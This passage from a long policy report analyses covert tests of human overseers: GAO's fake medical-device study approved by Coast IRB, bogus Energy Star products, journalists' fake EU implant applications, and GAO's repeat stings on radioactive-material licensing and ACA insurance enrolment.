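Coast's records give some idea of what a clean control might have shown. Representative Edward Markey said the records listed 356 protocols over five years and that Coast had approved every one, with a single dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber thought the list was incomplete and promised a full one. If Markey's figures were right, Coast's approval gave the public almost no information about whether a study was safe. A high approval rate is not necessarily a sign of negligence, since a board can insist on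 changes before approving a study and most companies presumably submit studies they expect to pass.

GAO reported only e-mail and fax contact with the boards, though Dueber told Congress that there had been "verbal" correspondence too. Kutz acknowledged that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed the investigators' ignorance. A board that routinely telephoned researchers might therefore do better than the test suggests, but none of the three boards did so here.

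Joanne Less, who ran the FDA's programme on good clinical practice, disputed GAO's claim that a real company could have started treating patients. A device this risky needs approval from the FDA as well as an IRB, and GAO did not test the FDA. The objection is reasonable, but the safeguard depends on the company applying to the FDA. Less conceded that the FDA would not necessarily know if a company failed to report that a board considered its device risky.

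The test showed that at least one established IRB would approve a study that two others thought appalling. HHS listed Coast, the IRB that approved it, on more than 70 assurances, and Coast had also approved drug studies by major pharmaceutical companies.

People in the industry disagreed about how widespread the problem was. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, the head of a rival board, as saying that there was "one bad apple" and that the system was working. Marjorie Speers, who ran the main organisation that accredits research protection programmes, called it "very naïve" to blame only independent boards. She thought some university and hospital boards could have made the same mistake, and said they often assume their colleagues' credentials are in order. Both had a commercial reason for their view, since his firm was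 taking over some of Coast's studies and none of the three boards in the test had her organisation's accreditation.

### Coast accuses GAO of crimes

Dueber told the subcommittee that GAO had committed mail and wire fraud, forged a state medical licence and submitted a false FDA clearance number. Coast reported these acts to federal and state law enforcement and asked for prosecutions. It argued that only the executive branch may run a sting, and only when it has probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and nobody had accused Coast of a crime. Coast's lawyer wrote in a memorandum that the operation violated the separation of powers, according to Medical Device Daily (2009). Congress and GAO maintained that the operation was within their powers.

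The FDA at first sided with Coast, not knowing who was behind the fake company. Kutz said an FDA investigator was ready to go to the US Attorney about the company based only on Coast's letter.

At the hearing, members of Congress said little about the law and focused on Coast. "You didn't do your work. We caught you," Stupak told Dueber. Greg Walden, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called Dueber's testimony a pathetic attempt to avoid responsibility. Markey told Dueber that GAO and the subcommittee were doing the company a real service.

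Dueber also argued that Coast had never encountered a fraudulent study and had no reason to expect one. This is a reasonable excuse for accepting a forged licence, a mistake the other boards may also have made. It does not excuse approving the protocol, because Fox and Argus objected to the study without realising it was fake. Dueber's complaint about the cost was stronger. He said Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. He would have preferred the government to invite the industry to a conference on what needed fixing.

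A conference would probably not have revealed that Coast's chair voted on protocols without reading them. By the end of the hearing, Dueber accepted that the test had done some good. Coast had changed its procedures and now checked licences, FDA clearances and whether a company existed.

### The shutdown and the 300 trials

On April 14, 2009, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter citing five violations. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) says Coast agreed to review no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to allow no new participants into existing ones. About 300 studies and 3,000 researchers depended on Coast. The FDA said it knew of no other Coast study that lacked proper protections and called the restrictions precautionary. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by the Northwest Association for Biomedical Research's *Coast IRB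 and undercover operation* (2009), this was the FDA's largest shutdown of an IRB to date.

The FDA had already inspected Coast four times. The first three inspections found minor problems. The fourth, in July 2007, followed a complaint and led to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008). Among other things, the FDA found that Coast's previous chief executive had assigned a fast-track review to someone with only a high-school education. Coast then submitted a plan to correct the problems, which the FDA reviewed. Coast approved the gel about seven months after the warning letter.

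Less explained that FDA inspectors typically spend a few days at a board and follow two or three studies through its files, which is a good way to find missing records. The SACHRP (2023) recommendations, by a committee that advises HHS on human research, note that FDA findings tend to concern matters such as minutes, quorums and missing parts of consent forms. Inspectors rarely conclude that a board misjudged whether a study's benefits justified its risks. After the planted protocol, the FDA cited Coast for failing to make that judgement.

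Coast closed before it could show whether it had improved. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reported two weeks after the letter that several significant customers had left and the company had decided to close. FDA officials met Coast's managers in Colorado Springs to discuss how to limit the disruption to patients and sponsors. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that Coast would work to transfer its roughly 300 active trials to other accredited boards.

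Customers may have been right to leave, but the disruption also affected researchers and patients who had nothing to do with the gel. The FDA let existing participants continue because it had to consider how any further restrictions would affect them. In 2009, other boards could take over Coast's work, but the market has since become more concentrated. Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, although they make up only about 2% of all US boards. Two for-profit companies, WCG and Advarra, dominate that business, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*. A regulator would find it much harder to shut down either company if it failed a test as badly as Coast did.

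### How rarely inspectors visit

About 1,800 organisations in the United States now run about 2,300 IRBs. GAO found in 2023 that OHRP aimed to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year. Even at four a year, it would need about 450 years to visit every organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, or one for every 13 or 14 organisations.

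In a review completed in 2024, the FDA found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every IRB once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number. The FDA therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no timetable for the rest. OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its own efforts to improve.

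More inspections would not reveal how many dangerous studies IRBs approve. GAO pointed out that neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people, and recommended that HHS bring experts together to find ways to measure this. One of GAO's suggestions was "mock protocols", which could be planted cases like the gel.

The advisory committee, SACHRP, preferred to rely on inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, though it admitted that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It did not assess mock protocols in its advice, but it warned that two boards can reasonably reach different decisions on the same study because they may weigh principles such as protecting participants from harm and respecting their choices differently. This would be a serious problem for a test that used borderline cases. It matters much less for a protocol like GAO's, because a board cannot assess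 the risks of a gel without knowing what is in it, whatever weight it gives each principle.

HHS held several meetings on the subject in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. HHS did not adopt mock protocols or any other new measure.

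## Bogus products sent to certifiers: Energy Star and European medical devices

In June 2009, GAO investigators began another undercover test, applying for the Energy Star label for energy-efficient products with 20 products they had invented. The government certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. Journalists in Europe later ran a similar test on the private companies that certify medical devices, but they stopped before any company had to make a final decision, so their results are harder to interpret.

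### Twenty products that did not exist

The Energy Star label marks products as using less energy than comparable ones. At the time of the test, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy jointly ran the programme, which covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. The label was voluntary but worth money. Federal agencies generally had to buy certified products, households could claim tax credits of up to $1,500 for some of them, and the states were preparing to distribute nearly $300 million in rebates.

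In GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone number. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme phoned or visited them, and in two cases nobody looked at the website. The partners could download the label immediately, although under the programme's rules they should have had a product approved first. A dishonest company could therefore have put the label on its boxes without applying for certification.

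The investigators then submitted their 20 products, which ranged from a boiler and a refrigerator to a string of decorative lights. All of them met the programme's efficiency criteria on paper. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within 24 hours. Real companies found two of the fictitious firms on the Energy Star website and asked to buy their products, and one firm received requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter.

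The detection rate depends on how one counts the three unanswered applications. It is 10% if they were misses, 12% if they are left out, and 25% if Energy Star was about to reject all three. Two of them, for a battery charger and an "electric office hammer", had been waiting for more than three months, which may have been because reviewers were suspicious or because they were busy.

### Absurd and plausible plants

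Most of the 20 products were plausible. The refrigerator, for example, did not exist, but its figures looked ordinary, so even a careful reading of the form could not have exposed it. A plausible submission with false figures tests whether anyone verifies the claims, for instance by phoning the laboratory that supposedly did the measurements.

GAO submitted a petrol-powered alarm clock to test whether anyone read the application. The model was called "Black Gold" and was the size of a small generator, 18 inches by 15 by 10. The marketing description called it "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". EPA officials later said that probably nobody had read this, because the clock's energy figures were plausible. An automated system had processed the application, and it flagged applications for human review only when the figures looked unusual. The clock was a slightly odd choice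 of violation, since the claim about the electric bill would be true of a clock that runs on petrol.

A person reviewed the investigators' application for a room air cleaner. The manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it, and the investigators had left out the file number for a required safety standard. An official asked whether the product met the standard, accepted an e-mail saying it did, and never asked for the missing number. Energy Star approved the air cleaner in 11 days. EPA officials conceded that the website check had either failed or never happened.

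Some of the planted products had a subtler fault, which was an implausibly high efficiency claim. The investigators claimed that one dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the programme's list. Energy Star asked whether the figure was right, the investigators confirmed it by e-mail without evidence, and the product soon appeared on the website. Nobody questioned similar claims for a heat pump. The dehumidifier is perhaps the most worrying of the 20 products, because an official noticed the planted fault and the product still got through. This was a miss by the standard TSA applies to its screeners, who must keep an item out as well as notice it.

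Newspapers like absurd plants because anyone can see, without technical knowledge, that a petrol-powered clock should not have an energy-saving label. The agency that approved it can hardly defend the decision. But catching absurd plants is weak evidence that an overseer would catch real cheating. An official who would reject the clock may still approve every refrigerator with invented figures, which a real cheat is much more likely to submit. A regulator that wants a useful detection rate therefore needs mostly plausible plants, with perhaps a few absurd ones to check whether reviewers are paying attention at all.

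GAO sensibly began with products that resembled ones already on the list and submitted an implausible one, the clock, late in the investigation. If it had submitted the clock first and an official had read the description, the other applications might have received far more scrutiny than usual.

### Figures that nobody checked

GAO concluded that the main cause was that Energy Star did not verify the energy figures manufacturers reported. Energy Star required an independent check for only four of the 20 products, and their results were very different from those of the other 16.

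| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent check required (4 products)** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **No independent check required (16 products)** | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The two rejected products, a ventilating fan and a compact fluorescent light bulb, had plausible figures, and officials needed no engineering judgement to reject them. The investigators claimed that a trade association's testing body had tested the fan, but officials checked that body's register and the fan wasn't listed. The bulb lacked the required certification from a designated laboratory.

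Four products are too few to estimate how well independent checks work. Still, among the products not subject to an independent check, every one that received an answer was certified, so it's hard to blame the result on a few careless officials. They were mostly following a procedure that relied on manufacturers to tell the truth. Retraining them would not have helped much with the refrigerator. The air cleaner, the only certified product in the top row, shows that requiring outside evidence does little good if officials accept the manufacturer's word that the evidence exists.

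Government auditors knew about the weakness before the undercover test. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general found no evidence that self-certification was effective. The test showed how little effort it took to exploit that weakness.

The two agencies agreed that the programme relied on self-certification but argued that other safeguards would catch cheats later. The EPA retested some products after they went on sale, and manufacturers tested their rivals' products and reported false claims. Competitors' complaints had led to a dispute over the energy use of some LG refrigerators, and the Department of Energy had ordered LG to remove the label from some of them. This defence is reasonable for a popular refrigerator, which a rival can buy and measure, but weaker for obscure products, because the EPA retested only products that sold in high volumes. GAO did not test these safeguards, so its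 detection rate applies only to the decision to certify.

Officials also hoped the threat of prosecution would deter false claims. The forms warned applicants about the False Statements Act but cited the wrong title of the US Code.

In December 2009, three months before GAO's report, the EPA had published a plan to have outside laboratories test most kinds of product before certification. The undercover test was therefore not the only reason for the changes that followed. From 2011 the EPA required manufacturers to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by a recognised outside body. The certifiers also retest a sample of models each year. Those retests can show how many genuine products fall short of their claims, but not how many bogus applications a certifier would approve. Another round of planted products could measure that. The Trump administration planned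 in 2025 to end Energy Star, but Congress continued to fund it for fiscal year 2026.

The reform also assigned the checking to companies that manufacturers choose and pay. Europe had long used such companies to certify medical devices.

### Europe's private certifiers of medical devices

A company needs a *CE mark* to sell a hip implant or a surgical mesh in the European Union. For riskier devices, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company, that a national government has designated to assess devices. The notified body reviews the technical file and inspects the manufacturer. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device in every EU country.

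Manufacturers pay the notified body and can choose one from any member state, so they can shop around, as is possible with American ethics boards. This also limits what a careful government can do alone. Even if the Netherlands supervised its own notified body strictly, it would still have to accept an implant approved by a lenient one in another member state.

### A hip modelled on a recalled implant

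In 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant and looked for a notified body that would approve it. Godlee (2012) explained in *Undercover action* that the reporters had modelled the device on a real implant that its manufacturer recalled on safety grounds in 2010. This made it a much better planted violation than the gel in the ethics board test, because the original hip had already failed in patients, whereas GAO had never established the gel's dangers.

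The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies then operating and eventually submitted what Godlee, the journal's editor, called a "glossy dossier" to one of them. That body was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the implant if the company supplied its manufacturing documents and passed a factory visit. Newcastle University's summary of the newspaper's coverage, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, instead describes two provisional approvals, first in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. One representative reportedly said they were on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

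Much of what the reporters found came from sales meetings. In Seoul, they posed as employees of a Chinese device company and met four men from a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body (Cohen, 2012, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*). The men said they had more than 1,000 clients and would, in Cohen's words, "effectively guarantee" the hip access to the European market. In Turkey, two notified bodies told reporters they would loosen requirements to speed up an approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

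These results don't give a detection rate. The 14 notified bodies can't be scored as one failure and 13 passes, because the 13 may never have seen the full file. *Deborah Cohen, BMJ investigator*, a secondhand account from Mesh Medical Device News Desk, reports that only four of the 14 raised concerns about the hip. That count isn't a detection rate either, because a salesperson who raises no concerns at a first meeting has not assessed the device.

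The Slovak certifier, EVPU, declined to comment, and the Czech one, ITC, said it had complied with the law. SGS, another certifier in the story, said its technical review would have identified the problems with an all-metal hip and that it would have refused the device a CE mark. SGS may be right, but the reporters do not appear to have sent it the full application, which would have settled the question.

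ITC's answer raises a more awkward problem for the testers. A certifier that approves a bad device has missed a violation only if the device breaks the rules, and the rules at the time were weak. The Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, complained in 2014 that a company could market a device on the basis of a literature review when the Netherlands thought it should need a clinical study. If the file for the hip met that standard, the test exposed a defect in the law as much as in the notified body. Patients would suffer either way, but better supervision of certifiers would not stop a device that the law allows.

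The *BMJ* took more care over the ethics of its test than most undercover reporters do. Its own ethics committee approved the plan. Godlee said the journal took part because there was a pressing public interest and no other way to get the information.

### A fruit net offered as surgical mesh

Two years later Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch television programme *Radar*, submitted a more absurd product. Schouten had spoken to dozens of women with bleeding, pain and other complications from transvaginal mesh, a net that surgeons implant to hold sagging pelvic organs in place. To find out how such products got approved, Schouten bought a net bag of mandarins, photographed the net and applied to have it certified as an implant.

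The application also stated that 30% of the women who received the mesh would be permanently injured, a much worse fault than the photographs. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2019) reported that three notified bodies reviewed the application and none flagged any safety concerns. Schouten proposed a wider investigation to the consortium in 2016, and in November 2018 some 250 journalists in 36 countries published the results as the Implant Files.

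The photographs alone would not have proved much, because the net was made of polypropylene, a common material for real surgical mesh, and Schouten had noticed that the two looked alike. But the injury figure, like the description of the petrol-powered clock, tested whether anyone had read the file. A reviewer who read it should have stopped at that figure.

Accounts of how far the application got vary widely. In ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), Schouten recalls going undercover with a hidden camera and hearing that the certifier saw no problem with selling the device. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implant Files, les autorités sanitaires s'expliquent* reports that three bodies gave approval in principle for a CE mark. *Medical device industry* (Lenzer, 2018) also refers to several notified bodies, while PMLive mentions only one.

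The French device manufacturers' association, Snitem, rejected the story. It said in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La réplique des fabricants* that no notified body had issued a CE mark and that Schouten had stopped well before the basic checks on whether the file was admissible. In the same newspaper's *Polémique sur les DM, le Snitem répond*, the association said the net had gained only the right to a review and would have failed within the first five minutes of an audit.

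### What a preliminary yes is worth

The manufacturers are right that nobody certified the fruit net, though some of the coverage suggested otherwise. The day after the broadcast, Dutch member of parliament Renske Leijten held up a net of mandarins in the chamber and said that under European rules it could get a certificate for implantation in women. Her claim went further than the test had. Energy Star put GAO's products on its public list, but both European tests ended with at least one major check still to come, and neither product had the factory it would have needed for certification.

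A factory visit, one of the remaining checks, can reveal that a company doesn't exist or can't make its product consistently, but it doesn't reassess whether a hip implant is safe. By Godlee's account, the notified body had already accepted the design, which contained the planted fault. A real manufacturer with a good factory and the same faulty design might well have received a certificate. The hip test is therefore stronger evidence than the certifiers' reply suggests, even though it involved only one or two applications.

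The fruit net case is harder to judge. If three notified bodies really reviewed the file, as ICIJ reports, they missed a glaring warning about patient safety, and a later audit would only have given them a second chance to find it. If Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's source at Snitem is right, nobody had begun to assess the file, so nobody could have missed the warning yet. Both sides have an interest in their version. The most cautious reading is that one or more certifiers encouraged a customer whose paperwork should have alarmed them.

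A government could complete such a test more easily than a television programme could. It might persuade a real manufacturer to submit a deliberately flawed design, so that inspectors would find a working factory when they arrived. The government would then have to make sure that any certificate was cancelled before anyone could use it.

### How the EU tightened supervision

The Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the record of question time in the Dutch lower house on December 2, 2014, quotes Minister Schippers as calling it good journalism to test the system again and again. Schippers said the broadcast had clearly shown that the system failed and that this was no surprise.

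It was no surprise because the EU was already trying to repair the system. After a scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP, the European Commission proposed new legislation in 2012 and agreed on interim measures with member states. Rules adopted in 2013 set stricter requirements for the expertise and independence of notified bodies. Inspectors from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing these bodies, so governments no longer assessed their own countries' certifiers alone. By the time the fruit net was shown on television, ten notified bodies had lost their designation. Snitem (2019) counted 87 notified bodies in 2012 and 59 in 2016.

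These changes began before the fruit net test and mostly before the fake hip test, so neither test caused them. The tests may have added pressure to complete them. In a letter of February 2015, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Hulpmiddelenbeleid in de gezondheidszorg* (2015), the minister, Schippers, promised to push for faster negotiations in Brussels and to raise the points from the broadcast there. Schippers also wanted to discuss the certifiers' social responsibility with them, and suggested that they might add a section on ethics to their code of conduct. The letter announced a compulsory joint audit of DEKRA, the only Dutch notified body at the time, but did not propose that the government submit bogus products itself.

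The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), took full effect in 2021. Every notified body had to apply again for its designation, which took about a year and a half on average, according to the Dutch government's answers to parliament in *Hulpmiddelenbeleid in de gezondheidszorg* (Tweede Kamer, 2019). In February 2020 only 11 had been designated, compared with 55 under the old rules, according to an answer to a question about a possible shortage of medical devices in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). Strict supervision of certifiers can leave too few of them to do the work, just as the closure of Coast left hundreds of trials needing a new board.

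Under the regulation, national authorities assess each notified body every year. They visit its offices, watch its staff audit a manufacturer, and recheck a sample of the technical files it has reviewed. They can also visit unannounced. Watching the staff audit is an open test, and rechecking the files is a version of the repeat inspections at American nursing homes. None of these methods involves a fictitious or deliberately flawed device.

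Since 2013 the EU has required notified bodies to make unannounced audits of factories, because PIP had shown that a company could prepare for an announced one. The authorities have not applied the same reasoning to the notified bodies' own desk work, where the equivalent would be a planted application.

The regulation addresses shopping around by requiring notified bodies to record refused and withdrawn applications in a database that other notified bodies can see. American officials considered a similar rule for ethics boards and dropped it. The database would complicate a covert test, because a tester who sent the same flawed device to several notified bodies and withdrew the first application would alert the others.

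The certifiers may still differ a good deal. BioMed (2025), an alliance of European medical societies, complained that manufacturers could not count on a predictable result when different notified bodies reviewed the same type of device. In its response to the 2014 broadcast, Radar's *Reactie*, the large notified body BSI called the programme's hidden-camera footage of its training course misleading, but said it had learned from clients who had transferred from other certifiers that a few applied the requirements unevenly.

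The Commission has proposed another revision of the rules. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, responded in *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) with suggestions about a new EU coordination office and the use of expert panels. A planted file would be unusually informative about the complaint about consistency. If an authority sent the same file for a flawed hip implant to ten notified bodies at once, differences in their decisions could not be due to differences in the devices.

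## Repeat tests by the GAO: radioactive material licences and health insurance subsidies

GAO's stings on ethics boards and the Energy Star label were one-offs, so they can't show whether an overseer improves after failing. But GAO has repeatedly tested both the regulators, led by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that license companies to hold radioactive material and the online marketplaces where Americans apply for subsidised health insurance.

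The licensing regulators largely fixed the weakness that GAO exposed in 2007, but NRC left a related one unfixed for years. The federal insurance marketplace approved nearly all of GAO's fictitious applicants for 2025, much as the marketplaces had for 2016. GAO changed its tests between rounds, so the results within each series are not fully comparable.

### GAO's rules for undercover work

Most of GAO's undercover tests begin with a request from Congress. Kutz (2007) explained in *Investigative Operations* that senior managers first decide whether the test is within GAO's authority, whether an agency's inspector general should do it instead, and whether it could harm anyone. Investigators then write a plan, which four managers must approve.

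The GAO does not warn the agency it is testing. Its investigators use only publicly available information and materials, so if they succeed, an outsider could too. This rule avoids the complaint made about TSA's testers that they know too much. If the investigators discover an immediate threat to public safety, they must stop and alert law enforcement. After the test, they tell the agency about it and may suggest remedies.

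Coast IRB accused GAO of crimes over the fake medical device, but NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says GAO broke no laws in its tests of NRC, because it has legal authority to investigate. In *Financial Management*, GAO's inspector general, Trzeciak (2014), also described GAO's investigators as authorised to work undercover, while calling for tighter control of the money they use.

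GAO follows investigation standards written by CIGIE, a council of federal inspectors general. The latest edition, *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025), no longer requires a formal written plan, so that safeguard now depends on GAO's own procedures.

### Three rounds of radioactive material tests

Hospitals, builders and factories that use radioactive material need a licence from NRC or from a state that NRC allows to issue licences. GAO warned in 2003 that terrorists might be able to exploit weaknesses in licensing. NRC sent out new screening guidance in December 2006, and GAO ran its first covert test of licensing to check whether the guidance worked.

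Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO had set up two companies that existed only on paper. GAO sent almost identical licence applications to NRC and to one state. NRC granted a licence in about four weeks. The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office first, so GAO withdrew its application because it had no office to show her.

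The state had long required such visits. NRC's guidance only suggested them, and an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip the checks it suggested. The two applications barely differed, so the state's visit requirement probably explains the different outcomes.

GAO told NRC about the test on June 1, 2007. NRC suspended its licensing programme and issued stricter interim guidance on June 12. It later directed its own offices and the states to visit every unknown applicant before granting a licence.

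In 2015 GAO tried again with three fictitious companies. This time it rented a space for each company but left the spaces empty. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials who visited two of the companies asked enough questions to stop the applications. The official who visited the third accepted GAO's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and that company got its licence. White (2016), a health physicist at NRC, stressed in the agency's public reply that GAO had succeeded "in only one case".

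The NRC responded by sending letters to the licensing states and providing extra training on site visits. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, including questions about whether they could keep the material secure.

In the third round, GAO presented forged licences to companies that sell radioactive material instead of applying for real ones. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted the licences and shipped the orders. GAO refused both deliveries, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper.

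According to NRC, a third order failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent. This was apparently the foreign seller that GAO says checked the licence with a state regulator. The state contacted the FBI, which contacted GAO. The seller lost the sale by making a check that American rules did not require.

| Report | Gatekeeper tested | Attempts | Successes for GAO | Main change in the test |
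|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2007** | NRC and one state | 2 | 1 | Companies had no premises |
| **2016** | NRC and state regulators | 3 | 1 | Companies had empty rented premises |
| **2022** | Sellers of the material | 3 | 2 | Forged licences, no application |

### Whether licensing improved

The share of fictitious companies that obtained a licence fell from one of two to one of three, which is almost no evidence of improvement. Regulators who caught half of all fake applicants would catch at least two of three in half of all tests with three applications. The result also depends on where GAO applied. NRC and 37 states were issuing licences by the time of the 2016 report, so three applications could test at most three of the 38 regulators.

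The test also changed to use rented premises, which made the companies harder to expose. But *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017) shows that GAO asked for a more dangerous category of material than in 2007, which should have attracted more scrutiny.

The way the applications failed is better evidence than the failure rate. In 2007, NRC gave a licence to a company with no premises, which a site visit would have exposed. By 2015, GAO needed premises for its three companies, and site visits still stopped two of them. The fix had therefore lasted about eight years, though it worked only when the visiting official asked hard questions. GAO later said that NRC had implemented all three of its 2007 recommendations, but one of them ineffectively.

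The 2022 result provides little evidence about licensing offices, because GAO tested the sellers. NRC also points out that it designed its main security improvements for the two most dangerous of five categories of material, which GAO did not try to buy. For those categories, sellers already had to confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator or through NRC's verification system. GAO ordered material from the third category, for which NRC did not specifically require such a check.

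This defence is accurate but incomplete. GAO had recommended in 2016 that NRC extend the requirement to the third category, and NRC's staff advised against it in 2017. The 2022 test therefore exploited a weakness that NRC already knew about. The foreign seller's phone call suggests that the missing check would have worked.

In December 2021, three months before they learned of the test, NRC's commissioners ordered work on a rule to require the check, so the test did not prompt that decision. GAO wanted NRC to impose the requirement immediately. NRC refused, arguing that GAO had considered the consequences of an attack without properly weighing its likelihood. A covert test can show whether a forged licence works, but it can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use one.

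In March 2024 NRC staff told GAO that a draft rule, apparently the one NRC had promised, would not go ahead because the commissioners had split 2–2 on whether to propose it. A 2009 proposal to track third-category material nationally had also failed on a 2–2 vote. GAO later reported that NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations it had received on such materials since 2012.

Fixes can also lapse. In a related case in 2006, GAO used fraudulent papers to get radioactive material through border crossings. US Customs and Border Protection changed its procedures, but GAO found in 2008, and again in 2018, that the agency was not carrying out the changes properly. GAO tried to test the next set of fixes undercover but gave up, partly because some foreign sellers would not use the shipper GAO had vetted for safety.

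### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government helps people buy private health insurance by paying part of the premium directly to the insurer. CMS, which also oversees nursing home inspections, runs the federal marketplace where people in most states apply. GAO first tested the system with fictitious applicants for 2014 coverage and repeated the test for 2015 and 2016.

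GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* describes the 2016 round, in which investigators submitted 15 applications in Virginia, West Virginia and California. One was for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer people, and the rest were for private plans. The Washington Times (2016) reported that all 15 were approved. Coverage never began for three of the applicants because their first payments did not go through, which does not show that anyone had detected them.

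GAO repeated the test in October 2024 with four fictitious applicants, and CMS approved all of them. For 2025 GAO used 20 identities, including the same four. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that CMS approved 19. GAO abandoned the other application when an insurance broker stopped replying, which is not evidence that anyone had spotted the fake identity. CMS later cancelled one applicant's coverage because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. The other 18 still had coverage in September 2025, which cost the government more than $10,000 a month.

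The marketplace can approve people and ask for documents afterwards, so an initial approval is not always a miss. It is fairer to count the applicants it eventually removed, which was one of 19 (5%) in the 2025 round. In the 2016 round, nearly all the applicants whose coverage had started kept it after GAO sent false documents or none.

GAO described the later results as generally consistent with the earlier ones, but the rounds differed. The 2016 applications tested checks on tax filing as well as identity, and some went to a state-run marketplace. The later applications all went to the federal marketplace, some through brokers. GAO's count for 2025 also stopped in September, when CMS still had time to remove more applicants.

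The 2024 round is even harder to compare. GAO applied so late in the year that the deadlines for sending documents fell after the coverage had ended. CMS could therefore have followed its timetable and still paid for all four people.

GAO tested too few applicants to show whether detection rose or fell between 2016 and 2025, but enough to conclude that detection of this kind of applicant was still poor. If CMS caught a quarter of applicants like GAO's, it would catch no more than one out of 19 only about 3% of the time.

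### Completed recommendations and lapsed controls

After the earlier tests, GAO made eight recommendations to CMS in February 2016 and eventually closed six of them as implemented. One concerned applicants whose Social Security numbers the marketplace could not verify, and CMS finished its new procedures for these cases in January 2019.

In 2024, the brokers' systems flagged invalid numbers for two of GAO's applicants. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre, and the applications still went through. As with the Energy Star dehumidifier, the overseer noticed the planted fault but approved the case. In one case, the marketplace also said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents that GAO had never sent.

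GAO also recommended that CMS assess the risk of fraud. CMS did so in 2018 and rated the likelihood of applicants using fraudulent documents as low, a rating meant for risks that were very rare or that nobody had reported. In the same assessment, CMS noted that GAO had already shown that this could happen. GAO closed the recommendation because CMS had produced the assessment, but this did not prove that the marketplace had become better at catching fraud.

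Some controls also lapsed between rounds. For plan years 2021 to 2024, CMS stopped acting on tax data that identified people who had not filed returns accounting for their earlier subsidies, partly because the pandemic had delayed the processing of returns. GAO had tested checks on tax filing in its 2016 round. In 2024 CMS suspended 850 agents and brokers on suspicion of fraud or abuse, but by May 2025 it had reinstated all of them, saying it needed to follow its legal procedures better.

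Agents and brokers earn commissions from insurers, so they have a reason to enrol as many people as possible. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that CMS still had weak checks on whether customers had agreed to what agents did in their names. Some states already send customers a one-time passcode to confirm their consent. The health department, which includes CMS, agreed with GAO's recommendation to strengthen controls, but CMS had not decided which controls to adopt.

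### What the insurance results cannot show

GAO repeatedly warns in its 2025 report that the results cannot "be generalized to the overall enrollment population". CMS gave only technical comments on the report and did not formally dispute the findings.

The figure "18 of 20" describes only GAO's fictitious applicants, most of whom kept their coverage. It does not show that 90% of the marketplace's customers are fictitious, or how often real fraudsters succeed, since they may use cruder or cleverer methods than GAO's.

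Kutz had claimed in 2007 that undercover tests give Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies perform under live conditions. Both statements can be true, because one success proves that a fake applicant can get through but doesn't show how often that happens.

GAO searched the marketplace's records for real fraud. In the records for plan year 2023, it found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers, about 0.2% of those linked to subsidies, that people had used to get more than a year's worth of coverage in that year. One number had been used for over 71 years of coverage. Typing errors explain some of these cases, so the total is not a count of fraud, but it is better evidence of the problem's scale than the covert tests are.

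Politicians have drawn much broader conclusions. In 2016 Kevin Brady, the Republican chair of a House committee, called GAO's results "further proof" that the health care law was not working as promised. Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025) noted that the 2025 report, which Republican lawmakers had requested, came out shortly before Senate votes on whether to extend larger subsidies.

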